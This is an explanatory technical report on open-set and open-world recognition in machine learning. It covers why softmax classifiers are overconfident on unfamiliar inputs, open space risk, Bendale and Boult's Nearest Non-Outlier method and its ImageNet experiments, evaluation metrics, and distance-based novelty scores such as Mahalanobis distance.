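# Open-set and open-world recognition: detecting inputs from categories never seen in training

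## What does it mean for a classifier to meet an unknown category?

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into a fixed list of categories while answering "unknown" for any input that belongs to none of them. It is a branch of machine learning, and most work on it concerns images. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits may receive a letter. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that handles flight bookings and weather queries but receives a request for music. An ordinary classifier assigns such inputs to one of its existing categories. Walter Scheirer and colleagues formally defined the problem in 2013. Two years later, Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult extended it to open-world recognition, in which the system also learns the new categories it encounters.

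In this report, a known class is a category with labelled examples in the training data. An unknown class has none and first appears when the system is in use.

### The forced choice

A neural classifier first turns its input into an embedding, a vector of numbers that should lie close to the vectors of similar inputs. From the embedding it computes one score for each known class. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. With scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for $K$ known classes, the share of class $k$ is

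$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The classifier divides a total of 1 among the known classes and answers with the class that gets the largest share. People commonly read that share as the classifier's confidence. As Sun and Dong point out in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023), this division leaves nothing for any other class. The classifier can be set to reject inputs whose largest share falls below some threshold, but this only works if unfamiliar inputs produce low shares, and often they don't.

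A small example shows why. The embedding is a single number, and each of two classes has a prototype, a point that represents the class (usually the mean of its training embeddings). The first prototype is at 0 and the second is at 4. The score for a class is minus half the squared distance between the input's embedding and the class's prototype.

An input at 2.5 lies 2.5 from the first prototype and 1.5 from the second, so its scores are −3.125 and −1.125. Softmax gives the second class a probability of about 0.88, which seems reasonable for a point somewhat nearer to it. An input at 20 lies 16 from the nearest prototype and resembles neither class. Its scores are −200 and −128, yet softmax gives the second class a probability that falls short of 1 by about 5 in 10<sup>32</sup>. This is higher than the 0.9997 it gives for an input exactly on the second prototype.

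For an input $x$ and a prototype $\mu$, the score expands to $-x^2/2 + \mu x - \mu^2/2$. The first term is the same for both classes, so it cancels in the softmax, which removes the information about how far away the input lies. The softmax output then depends only on the gap between the two scores, here $4x - 8$, which grows without limit as $x$ does.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that something similar happens in real networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region and never leaves it. From there, the gaps between scores grow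 in proportion to distance, just as in the example, and in almost every direction the confidence in some class tends to 1. The proof assumes a mild condition, that no two classes have identical slopes within a region. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the scores by a constant, cannot remove the effect.

The failure depends on the form of the scores. Hein and colleagues also showed that radial basis function networks give every class nearly the same probability far from the data, because their scores fall to zero with distance. If the scores in the example were $e^{-d^2/2}$ for distance $d$, each class would get a probability of one half for the input at 20, and a threshold would reject it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class of a particular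 form to a ReLU network. This class provably comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the data.

It is less clear how much the theorem explains in practice. It concerns inputs that can move off to infinity, but pixel values have fixed limits, so, as its discoverers acknowledge, it does not directly apply to images. A classifier can also fail on an unknown input that lands close to a known class. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, using an embedding of two numbers so that they could plot it. They then fed it characters from the Devanagari script. Many of the characters fell among the digits, and most received a high softmax score for some digit.

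### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

A classifier can be given a catch-all class, often called "background" or "garbage", trained on examples from outside the known classes, but nobody can collect examples of everything else. Dhamija and colleagues therefore divide the classes of unwanted inputs into known unknowns, which supply examples for the catch-all, and unknown unknowns, which are unlimited in number and appear only in use. In this report, "unknown classes" means unknown unknowns unless otherwise stated.

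*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) completes the scheme with "unknown knowns", classes that have no training examples but have a description, such as a list of attributes. Okapis are roughly this kind of class for a zoologist who has only read about them.

Dhamija and colleagues tested whether training on known unknowns (Latin letters) helps a digit classifier reject unknown unknowns (Devanagari characters). They set the threshold so that 1% of the Devanagari characters passed as digits, then measured the percentage of digits that each network still accepted and classified correctly. The figure was 8% for a plain softmax network and 75% for a network with a catch-all class trained on the Latin letters. It was 96% for a third network, which had no extra output but was trained to assign each letter roughly equal probabilities across the ten digits.

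Those gains are large, but training on letters prepares a network well for other letters. In a second experiment, the known classes were ten kinds of object in small photographs, and the catch-all class held photographs of other objects. When the unknowns were kinds of object left out of training, the catch-all raised the share of correct acceptances from 23% to 34%, again with 1% of unknowns wrongly accepted. When the unknowns were pictures of house numbers, it raised the share only from 46% to 48%, and the equal-shares training did worse than plain softmax, at 43%. In the digit experiment too, training on letters protected the network against photographs, but training on photographs gave no protection against letters. A catch-all class therefore helps to the extent that its examples resemble the unknowns that later arrive, which nobody can check in advance for a truly new category.

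### Neighbouring tasks

Several research communities study versions of this problem under different names. The table draws on comparisons by Geng and colleagues and in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021).

| Task | Given in training | Arrives in use | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | Labelled known classes | Known classes | A known class |
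| Classification with a reject option | Labelled known classes | Known classes | A known class, or "not sure" |
| Anomaly detection | Normal data, treated as one group; few or no outliers | Normal and abnormal inputs | "Normal" or "abnormal" |
| Zero-shot learning | Labelled known classes, plus descriptions of other classes | The described classes | One of the described classes |
| Open-set recognition | Labelled known classes | Known and unknown classes | A known class, or "unknown" |
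| Open-world recognition | Labelled known classes; later, labels for some rejected inputs | Known and unknown classes, over time | A known class or "unknown", then a classifier with the new classes added |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Usually labelled known classes; sometimes outlier examples | Inputs like the training data and inputs unlike it | A flag, usually alongside a known class |

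The reject option is easy to confuse with open-set recognition. In the example with two prototypes, an input at 2 lies midway between them and gets one half for each class. A reject option catches that input because it is ambiguous. It misses the input at 20, which belongs to neither class but is not ambiguous.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is broader in principle than open-set recognition, since an input can differ from the training data without belonging to a new category. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier of cats and dogs. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is still a dog, so the change in its appearance is a covariate shift. A fox is neither a cat nor a dog, so it is a semantic shift. Most OOD research concerns semantic shift, and Yang and colleagues argue that this research addresses the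 same problem as open-set recognition. They attribute the remaining differences to habit and theory. Open-set tests usually split one dataset, for instance treating six of the ten digits as known and four as unknown, whereas OOD tests add a second dataset. OOD researchers freely train on outlier examples, but open-set researchers tend to avoid them because they want a theoretical bound on open space risk, which is roughly how much of the space far from the training data a classifier assigns to its known classes.

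Even these differences have been fading. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for papers at leading conferences that applied vision-language models, which embed pictures and text in a common space, to open-set recognition, and found none. Such work was now called OOD detection, and it used the open-set tests. Some applied work still uses the older name. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) uses it for brain recordings, while noting that open-set recognition and OOD detection overlap substantially in practice.

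A vision-language model such as CLIP has trained on a vast number of captioned pictures from the internet, so hardly any object is new to it. To classify an image, the user supplies a list of labels and the model picks the one whose text embedding best matches the image. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) argues that this list now defines which classes are known, as the training set used to, and that an unknown class is one missing from the list.

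Miller and colleagues ran 50,000 photographs through six classifiers that choose from a list of labels. They did this twice, once with all 1,000 labels on the list and once with the right label removed, so that every answer in the second run was an error. CLIP got 31,023 photographs right in the first run. When those correct answers are pooled with the 50,000 forced errors from the second run, leaving out the first run's ordinary mistakes, 38% of the pool is correct. A softmax threshold that kept 95% of CLIP's correct answers raised this only to 46%, because about 69% of the forced errors also passed the threshold. Simply adding labels to the list made both ordinary accuracy and the rejection of unknowns worse. The six models all predate 2024, but better embeddings alone would not remove the forced choice from a list.

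### Counting the errors

An open-set classifier can fail by flagging a familiar input, by accepting an unfamiliar one, or by accepting a familiar one and naming the wrong class. No single number covers all of this well. Suppose a test contains 1,000 inputs from known classes and 200 from unknown ones. The system gives each input a novelty score, which is higher the less the input resembles the known data, and flags every input above a rejection threshold. These invented counts describe one system at two thresholds:

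| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Known input, accepted, right class | 880 | 670 |
| Known input, accepted, wrong class | 70 | 30 |
| Known input, flagged | 50 | 300 |
| Unknown input, accepted as some known class | 80 | 10 |
| Unknown input, flagged | 120 | 190 |

The false alarm rate is the share of known inputs that the system flags, which is 5% at the high threshold and 30% at the low one. The detection rate is the share of unknown inputs that it flags, which is 60% at the high threshold and 95% at the low one. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC equals the chance that a random unknown input gets a higher novelty score than a random known one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Joining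 the two points above and the curve's endpoints with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.89.

FPR@95 describes a single point on the curve. Here it means the false alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of unknown inputs, which is 30% in the table. Published figures are comparable only if they use the same definition, and papers differ on which group they treat as "positive". *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats unknown inputs as positive, as here. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, treats known inputs as positive. Its FPR@95 is the share of unknown inputs accepted as known when the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs, which is 40% for the system in the table. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating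 out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that never state which one they use. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

Unlike these figures, the open-set classification rate (OSCR), which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, takes into account whether an accepted input got the right class. For every threshold, it plots the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unknown inputs that it wrongly accepts. Two points on the curve can be read from the table: 88% of known inputs at 40% of unknown inputs, and 67% at 5%. Some papers report the area under this curve. *SmoothOperator* (2026) also reports the share of known inputs accepted and correctly classified when 5% of unknown inputs are accepted, which is 67% in the table.

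The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. At the high threshold, the system assigns 1,030 inputs to known classes and gets 880 right, so its precision is 85%. There are 1,000 known inputs, so its recall is 88% and its F-measure is 0.87. This calculation pools all the known classes. It follows the advice of Geng and colleagues not to treat "unknown" as another class, since the system has no examples of it to learn from. Sun and Dong describe a version that does treat "unknown" as a class, so F-measures from different papers may not be comparable. Plain accuracy is a worse measure because a system that rejects everything scores 90% if nine in ten test inputs are unknown.

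A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still work poorly. On a test with six known classes of small photographs, *TriScore* (2026) reports an AUROC of 85.5% and an FPR@95 of 70% for the largest softmax share. At the threshold that gets 95% of one group right, the detector gets 70% of the other group wrong, whether known or unknown inputs count as positive.

Benchmarks often use a different threshold for each set of unknowns, but a system in use has only one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested the detection method ODIN with a classifier trained on ten kinds of object, setting the threshold to give a false alarm rate of 5%. ODIN missed 4% of the unfamiliar images from one dataset, 11% from a second, and 51% from a third, a collection of house numbers on which its AUROC was still 90%.

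## How did Bendale and Boult define open-world recognition?

In *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015), Bendale and Boult defined open-world recognition as a repeating cycle. A system rejects inputs that fit none of its known classes, people label the rejected inputs, and the system adds the new classes to those it knows. The rejection step builds on earlier work by Boult, Walter Scheirer and others, and starts from the idea that assigning a known class to a region where the classifier has no data is risky.

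### Open space risk

A support vector machine (SVM), in its simplest form, separates the examples of one class from all other examples with a flat boundary. It assigns everything on one side of the boundary to that class, however far from the training examples. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) describes an SVM that separates dogs from birds and frogs. It may label a raccoon "dog" only because raccoons fall on the dogs' side. Ordinary training minimises the empirical risk (the error on the training examples), which doesn't include this mistake because no training example lies far enough out.

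Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from known examples open space. Nothing there favours one label over another, so by the principle of indifference all labels, including those of unknown classes, should be equally likely. But a constant probability over an infinite region cannot add up to 1, so they consider only a large ball and measure the risk as a ratio of volumes.

Bendale and Boult use the following version. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the known training examples, $B_r(x_i)$ the ball of radius $r$ around example $x_i$, and $S_o$ a ball large enough to contain them all. Open space is what remains of the large ball after removing the small ones:

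$$\mathcal{O} = S_o - \bigcup_i B_r(x_i)$$

A recognition function $f_y$ is positive where the classifier accepts an input as class $y$. Let $V(Q)$ be the integral of $f_y$ over a region $Q$. The open space risk of $f_y$ is

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f_y) = \frac{V(\mathcal{O})}{V(S_o)}$$

If $f_y$ equals 1 where the classifier accepts and 0 elsewhere, this is the share of the accepted volume that lies in open space.

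The earlier example had prototypes at 0 and 4. If the second class has training examples at 3 and 5, and $r = 1$, the space near these examples runs from 2 to 6. A rule that accepts everything within 3 of the second prototype covers 1 to 7. Two of those six units are open space, so the risk is one third. A classifier that picks the nearest prototype assigns everything above 2 to the second class. If $S_o$ extends 100 units on either side of zero, 94 of the 98 accepted units are open space, so the risk is 96%. If it extends 1,000 units, the risk is 99.6%.

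Accepting nothing would avoid open space altogether, but the classifier would be useless. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the function that minimises a sum of two risks:

$$\arg\min_f \left\{ R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f) \right\}$$

Here $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the empirical risk and the constant $\lambda_r$ is its weight. A designer can also set hard limits, such as a maximum share of other classes' training examples that the function may accept.

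The open space risk depends on choices that the data do not determine. With $r = 2$ instead of 1, the space near the two examples runs from 1 to 7, and the rule whose risk was one third now has a risk of zero. Scheirer and colleagues call their ratio "only one theoretical possibility". The review *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes the main challenge as defining open space so that the risk is practical to compute. Bendale and Boult do not report a value of the risk for their own system, but use the concept to decide which kinds of score are acceptable.

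### Scores that fall with distance

Scheirer and colleagues' first remedy was the 1-vs-set machine, which adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so that the class occupies the slab between them. In more than one dimension, the slab still extends forever in the directions parallel to its faces.

Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, instead placed a condition on the score. In a compact abating probability (CAP) model, the probability of belonging to a class falls as a point moves away from the known data. Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, restate the formal condition. A score $A$ is abating if every point $x$ has some training example $x^*$ of the class for which

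$$0 < A(x) \le \Psi(d(x, x^*))$$

where $d$ is distance and $\Psi$ is a continuous, decreasing function whose square has a finite integral, which forces it towards zero at large distances. The score itself may rise and fall, but it has to stay under this falling ceiling.

A threshold can then keep the classifier from accepting points in open space. Suppose it accepts only points whose score exceeds $\Psi(r)$. For any accepted point, $\Psi(d)$ must also exceed $\Psi(r)$, so the distance $d$ is less than $r$. The point therefore lies within $r$ of a training example, which by definition puts it outside open space.

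Using distances in a score is not enough to satisfy the condition. A popular type of SVM computes

$$\sum_i y_i \alpha_i e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2} + b$$

and accepts a point when the result is positive. The weights $\alpha_i$ are never negative, $y_i$ is 1 for examples of the class and −1 for other examples, and $b$ is a constant. Far from all the examples, the exponential terms vanish and only $b$ remains. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, proved that the accepted region is finite if and only if $b$ is negative. With a positive $b$, the SVM accepts every point that is far enough away. Ordinary training can produce either sign. Even a negative $b$ only makes the region finite, and a finite region can still contain a lot of open space.

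### The 2015 definition

The algorithms that came out of this work trained an SVM for each class against all the others and then calibrated its scores. Bendale and Boult considered this approach unsuitable for adding classes one after another, so their definition covers adding new classes as well as rejecting inputs from unknown ones.

At time $t$ the system knows a set of classes $\mathcal{K}_t$, numbered with positive integers, and the number 0 stands for "unknown". A solution to open-world recognition is a tuple $[F, \varphi, \nu, L, I]$:

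- The recognition function $F(x)$ returns a class number or 0. It relies on $\varphi(x)$, a list with one score for each known class, and each of these scoring functions must keep open space risk under control.
- The novelty detector $\nu(\varphi(x))$ decides from the scores whether the input is unknown. If it returns 0, so does $F$. Otherwise $F$ returns the class with the highest score. The simplest detector checks whether that score exceeds a threshold.
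- The labelling process $L$ assigns a class number to each rejected input. If it finds $m$ new classes, they join the known set, which becomes $\mathcal{K}_{t+1}$.
- The incremental learning function $I_t$ takes the newly labelled data and adds $m$ scoring functions to $\varphi$. These must control open space risk too.

Bendale and Boult write that all the steps should ideally be automatic, but they assume that people do the labelling. In *The Extreme Value Machine*, Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) list the further task of choosing which rejected inputs are worth labelling. That choice matters when a system rejects more inputs than people can examine.

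The labellers see only the inputs the system rejects. A known input rejected by mistake wastes some of their time, but an unknown input accepted as a known class never reaches them. For instance, with an acceptance radius of 3 around the prototype at 4, the system would assign inputs from a new class clustered near 5 to the second class, and the new class would go undiscovered. Controlling open space risk does not prevent this, because the new class lies close to known examples.

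### Two theorems and what they guarantee

The definition requires scoring functions that control open space risk, and Bendale and Boult proved two theorems that show how to construct them. The first concerns combinations of CAP models. Let $M_1, \dots, M_\eta$ be such models for a class $y$, and let

$$M(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\eta} c_j M_j(x), \qquad 0 \le c_j \le 1$$

For any tolerated risk $\delta \ge 0$, there is a threshold $\tau^*$ at which the combined model has $R_{\mathcal{O}}(M_{\tau^*}) \le \delta$.

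It is enough to prove this for $\delta = 0$. The 2014 result gives each model a threshold at which it accepts no open space. If we set each model's score to zero wherever it fails its threshold and then add the scores, the sum is positive only where at least one model accepts, so the combined region lies inside a finite union of regions without open space. The same argument covers the maximum of several models. To get a single threshold for all the models, Bendale and Boult take the smallest of their thresholds, which is correct if the thresholds are maximum distances but has to be the largest if they are minimum scores.

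The theorem guarantees that a safe threshold exists, but not that it is useful. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that at zero risk there may be "minimal or no generalization ability", meaning that the classifier may reject new members of the class it has learned. In the example with training points at 3 and 5, if $r = 0.5$, the space near the training points consists of two intervals, from 2.5 to 3.5 and from 4.5 to 5.5. The prototype at 4 falls in the gap between them. Every interval centred on the prototype then contains open space, so a rule based on distance from the prototype achieves zero risk only by accepting nothing.

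The second theorem is meant to let a classifier measure distances in a transformed space, usually one with fewer dimensions. Let $T$ be a linear map from $n$ dimensions to $m$, and let $\mathcal{O}' = T(\mathcal{O})$ be the image of open space under it. If a CAP model $M'$ has an open space risk of at most $\delta$ in the transformed space, then the model $M(x) = M'(Tx)$, applied to the original inputs, satisfies $R_{\mathcal{O}}(M) < \varepsilon\delta$ for some constant $\varepsilon$.

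If $T$ keeps all the dimensions, it multiplies every volume by the same factor, and the ratio in the definition of risk does not change. If it discards $n - m$ dimensions, every accepted point of open space still has its image in the accepted part of $\mathcal{O}'$. The original point also lies inside $S_o$, a ball of radius $r_o$, so each discarded coordinate can vary by at most $2r_o$. The accepted volume of open space is therefore at most

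$$c\,\delta\,(2r_o)^{n-m}$$

for some finite $c$. Bendale and Boult warn that this bound is generally loose and that the risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of missing dimensions. With $r_o = 10$, for example, each discarded dimension multiplies the bound by 20, and three of them multiply it by 8,000.

Discarding dimensions causes a more basic problem, because it can map distant points to the same point. Suppose a plane has one training example at the origin, with $r = 1$ and $r_o = 10$. A projection keeps only the first coordinate, and the classifier accepts any point where that coordinate is between −0.5 and 0.5. On the projected line, everything it accepts is within 1 of the training example, so the accepted region appears to contain no open space. In the plane, however, the classifier accepts a strip about 20 units long, including the point (0, 9), and about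 90% of that strip is open space.

This does not contradict the theorem, because $\mathcal{O}'$ is the image of the original open space, not the set of points on the line that are far from the data. In the example, that image covers the whole interval from −10 to 10, including the point where the training example lands, so a classifier could have zero risk there only by accepting nothing. When the large ball is much wider than the small ones, any projection that discards dimensions tends to have this effect, which makes the zero-risk guarantee nearly vacuous.

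The theorem also applies only to linear maps, and a neural network's embedding is not linear. In the experiment by Dhamija and colleagues, a trained network showed the same kind of overlap, with some Devanagari characters mapped among the digits.

### From nearest class mean to Nearest Non-Outlier

Bendale and Boult built their system on nearest-class-mean (NCM) classification, which assigns an input $x$ to the class whose prototype, the mean $\mu_k$, is nearest. They used a version by Thomas Mensink and colleagues that learns a matrix $W$ from training data and measures distance as $\lVert W^\top x - W^\top \mu_k \rVert$. The matrix gives more weight to differences that help separate the classes. After $W$ is learned, adding a class only requires computing its mean.

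Mensink and colleagues convert the distances into probabilities with softmax, which again produces false confidence on inputs far from the training data. Bendale and Boult add that each new class changes the probabilities of all the old ones, which makes the probabilities hard to interpret as the system grows.

Their alternative, Nearest Non-Outlier (NNO), scores each class separately. The score should be highest at the prototype, fall with distance and reach zero at some radius $\tau$. A straight line does this: $1 - d/\tau$. Bendale and Boult divide it by the volume of an $m$-dimensional ball of radius $\tau$, which gives

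$$\hat f_i(x) = \frac{\Gamma(\frac{m}{2}+1)}{\pi^{m/2}\,\tau^m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\lVert W^\top x - W^\top \mu_i \rVert\right)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. If no class has a positive score, NNO answers "unknown". Otherwise it picks the class with the highest score.

Bendale and Boult intended the factor in front to make the score integrate to 1 over the ball, like a probability density, but the integral is $1/(m+1)$. This does not affect any decision, because the factor is the same for every class. In effect, NNO chooses the nearest prototype and rejects the input if that prototype is $\tau$ or more away.

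With prototypes at 0 and 4, a radius of 3 and no transformation, the factor is 1/6:

| Input | Score for prototype at 0 | Score for prototype at 4 | NNO's answer | Largest softmax share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.056 | A tie between the classes | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.028 | 0.083 | Second class | 0.88 |
| 8 | −0.278 | −0.056 | Unknown | Almost 1 |
| 20 | −0.944 | −0.722 | Unknown | Almost 1 |

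NNO rejects the inputs at 8 and 20, where softmax confidence is highest. It accepts the ambiguous input at 2 because that input is close enough to both prototypes.

Suppose the system also rejects inputs at 19 and 21, and people label all three inputs around 20 as a new class. NNO adds their mean, 20, to its list of prototypes and then accepts inputs between 17 and 23 as the new class. It leaves $W$ and $\tau$ unchanged.

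NNO uses the same radius for compact classes and widely scattered ones. Rudd and colleagues, who include Boult, object that it uses distances from class means and does not otherwise account for how the data are distributed. They also say that it lacks strong theoretical grounding, a criticism that Jang and Kim repeat. Two theorems support the method, but they do not determine which radius to use or how it should vary between classes. OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced soon afterwards, models the distances of each class separately.

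### The ImageNet experiments

Bendale and Boult tested NNO on the 2010 edition of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, 1.2 million training images and 150,000 test images. They represented each image by counting how often each of 1,000 "visual words" appeared in it, rather than by using a neural network. Visual words are recurring local patterns that SIFT, an older, hand-designed technique, picks out.

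They set aside 500 classes as known and 500 as unknown. In one experiment they learned the distance matrix from 50 classes and then added 50 at a time until they reached 200. In the other they started with 200 classes and added 100 at a time until they reached 500. At each stage they tested the system with no unknown classes and with 100, 200 and 500 of them. Learning the matrix took 15 hours for 50 classes and 22 hours for 200. Adding a class was almost immediate, apart from the time needed to process its images.

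To choose $\tau$, they split the initial training classes three times into classes to learn and classes to treat as unknown. Among the values that gave a recall of at least 90%, they picked 5,000, in the units of the learned distance, because it had the best F-measure. In the preprint's supplement, Bendale and Boult (2014) report that changing this value by 20% had only a small effect on open-set accuracy, although the number of correct answers fell quickly at smaller radii. The procedure needs no images of the real unknown classes, but it assumes that the classes held out in training resemble those that arrive later. This is reasonable here, since all of them came from ImageNet.

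When the test contained no unknown classes, NNO's ability to reject inputs made it only slightly less accurate than NCM. When unknown classes were added, NCM's accuracy fell sharply, while NNO's declined gradually. In the largest test, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, NNO improved on NCM by "almost 74%". This is presumably a relative improvement, not a difference in percentage points. For example, if NCM had scored 10%, NNO would have scored about 17%.

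NCM is a weak baseline in this test because it can never label an image "unknown". Bendale and Boult counted "unknown" as a class when measuring accuracy, so NCM gets every unknown image wrong. If every class has the same number of images, NCM cannot exceed 50% in the largest test, and a system that rejects everything scores exactly 50%. With 50 known and 500 unknown classes, NCM cannot exceed 9%, while rejecting everything scores 91%. Bendale and Boult knew that rejecting everything could produce high accuracy, so they required a recall of 90% when choosing the threshold.

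Comparisons with methods that can reject inputs are more informative. The preprint's supplement includes a version of NCM that labels an input "unknown" when the largest softmax probability is too low. With 50 initial classes and 100 unknown ones, it did about as badly as NCM without a threshold and much worse than NNO.

The 1-vs-set machine was a stronger baseline, doing slightly better than NNO with 50 known classes and worse with 200. Its original program took weeks to run, according to UCCS's *Open Vision*, the project page of Bendale and Boult's university laboratory, so the group wrote a faster version for this comparison. The 1-vs-set machine could not add classes, so Bendale and Boult tested it only on the initial ones. NNO did not consistently reject unknown classes better, so its clearest advantage was that it could add classes with little computation.

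In experiments on ImageNet 2012, reported in the preprint's supplement, NNO significantly outperformed NCM with both SIFT and another type of hand-designed image feature. Bendale and Boult concluded that NNO's advantage did not depend on the features, but they left neural-network features to future work and suggested placing an open-world classifier on top of them.

Bendale and Boult also noticed that the gap between NNO's accuracy with and without unknown classes narrowed as the system learned more classes. They conjectured that classification with a fixed list of classes comes to resemble open-world recognition as the list grows. According to the preprint, accuracy with unknown classes stayed relatively stable, while accuracy without them fell quickly towards it. The gap may therefore have narrowed simply because the classifier had more classes to confuse.

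The experiments did not run the full cycle. At each stage, Bendale and Boult added correctly labelled classes from the dataset, regardless of what the system had rejected in the previous test, so a wrong rejection could only have increased the labellers' workload. They point out that if the system had learned from its own test results, errors would have compounded and widened the differences between the algorithms. The 74% gain therefore measures rejection and classification with a growing list of classes, not the system's ability to discover those classes by itself.

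### Distance and novelty

Distance from known examples may also be the wrong measure of what deserves attention. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, found that researchers still used inconsistent definitions of novelty after decades of work. In their framework, a designer specifies for each task how to measure dissimilarity from past experience and how much dissimilarity counts as new. A separate regret function measures how much worse the system performs than the best possible one.

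They demonstrated the difference with a simulated cart that moves left or right to balance a pole. Changing the strength of the push made the cart's motion deviate from what the controller predicted, so the dissimilarity was measurable. Yet a nearly optimal controller balanced the pole just as well across a wide range of strengths, and failed only when the push was too weak to counter gravity or strong enough to knock the pole over.

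## How is distance from known categories measured?

NNO measures how far an input lies from a class mean, using hand-designed image features. Most later systems measure distance in a trained network's embedding space. Some measure it to a class mean, others to a learned point or to individual training examples, and they scale the directions of the space differently. Changing the reference point or the scaling can change which of two inputs looks more novel.

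### Distance to a class mean

Let $z$ be an input's $d$-dimensional embedding and $\mu_k$ the mean embedding of class $k$. The simplest novelty score is the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, $\min_k \lVert z - \mu_k \rVert$. Cosine similarity compares only directions:

$$\cos(z, \mu_k) = \frac{z^\top \mu_k}{\lVert z \rVert\,\lVert \mu_k \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between an input's feature vector $z$ and a category's prototype $\mu_k$ equals 1 when the two point the same way, whatever their lengths, so 1 minus the largest similarity can serve as a novelty score. Normalising the vectors, which means dividing each by its own length, puts them all on a sphere of radius 1. The squared Euclidean distance between them is then $2 - 2\cos(z, \mu_k)$, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity agree on which prototype is nearest.

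To set up either score, a system runs the training examples through the network once and averages the outputs for each class, as in NNO. This takes little storage. The system in *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (Pilarek, Musialek and Górska, 2026) stores 512 numbers, or about 2 KB, for each finger or hand it recognises. At that size, a million classes would take about 2 GB.

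Class means also work with a pretrained network. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) used BioCLIP 2 to compute embeddings of animal photographs. They converted the distances to the class means into class probabilities and trained a small classifier on the embeddings to produce a second set. An image counts as known if the two sets agree and both are concentrated on a few classes. The AUROC was 93.4% when the known classes were African animals and about 95% when they were Swedish animals. Using only the classifier's largest softmax probability gave 93.1% and 91.2%. The class means therefore added almost nothing in the African test, where the unknown species came from the same image collection as the known ones.

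### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose a class is centred on the origin, and its embeddings have a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Mahalanobis distance divides each displacement by the spread in that direction:

| Point | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 / 3 ≈ 1.33 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 |

With a threshold of 3, Euclidean distance rejects the point (4, 0) and accepts (0, 2), while Mahalanobis distance does the reverse. If the class follows a normal distribution, nearly one in five of its members lie at least as far out horizontally as (4, 0), but only about one in 16,000 lie at least as far out vertically as (0, 2).

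In general, the spread may run along any direction, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes it. The novelty score is the smallest squared distance to a class mean:

$$\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

Kimin Lee and colleagues applied this score to neural networks in 2018. They used one covariance matrix for all classes, which they estimated by subtracting from each training embedding the mean of its class and pooling the remainders:

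$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i-\mu_{y_i})(z_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top$$

A separate covariance matrix for each class would allow for differences in spread between classes, but estimating it takes far more data. For embeddings of 1,024 numbers, each matrix has 524,800 distinct entries. ImageNet has roughly 1,200 training images per class, barely more than the 1,025 needed to make the matrix invertible.

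The shared covariance matrix also causes errors. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the lengths of embeddings from the image classifier SwinV2 varied much more, both within and between classes, than the shared normal distribution allows. Longer embeddings got higher novelty scores whether or not the class was known, so many unknown images with short embeddings passed as known. Short embeddings also explain why, in other classifiers, the score often misses plain black or single-colour images, which should be easy to detect.

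Their remedy is to normalise every embedding before computing the means and the covariance. They tested it on NINCO, a set of unknown images whose makers had removed any that showed known classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, SwinV2 accepted 31% of the unknown images, down from 58%. Across 44 classifiers and five sets of unknown images, the average share accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three classifiers did slightly worse, two of which already had embeddings of about the expected lengths. The best classifier still accepted 17.7% of the unknown images.

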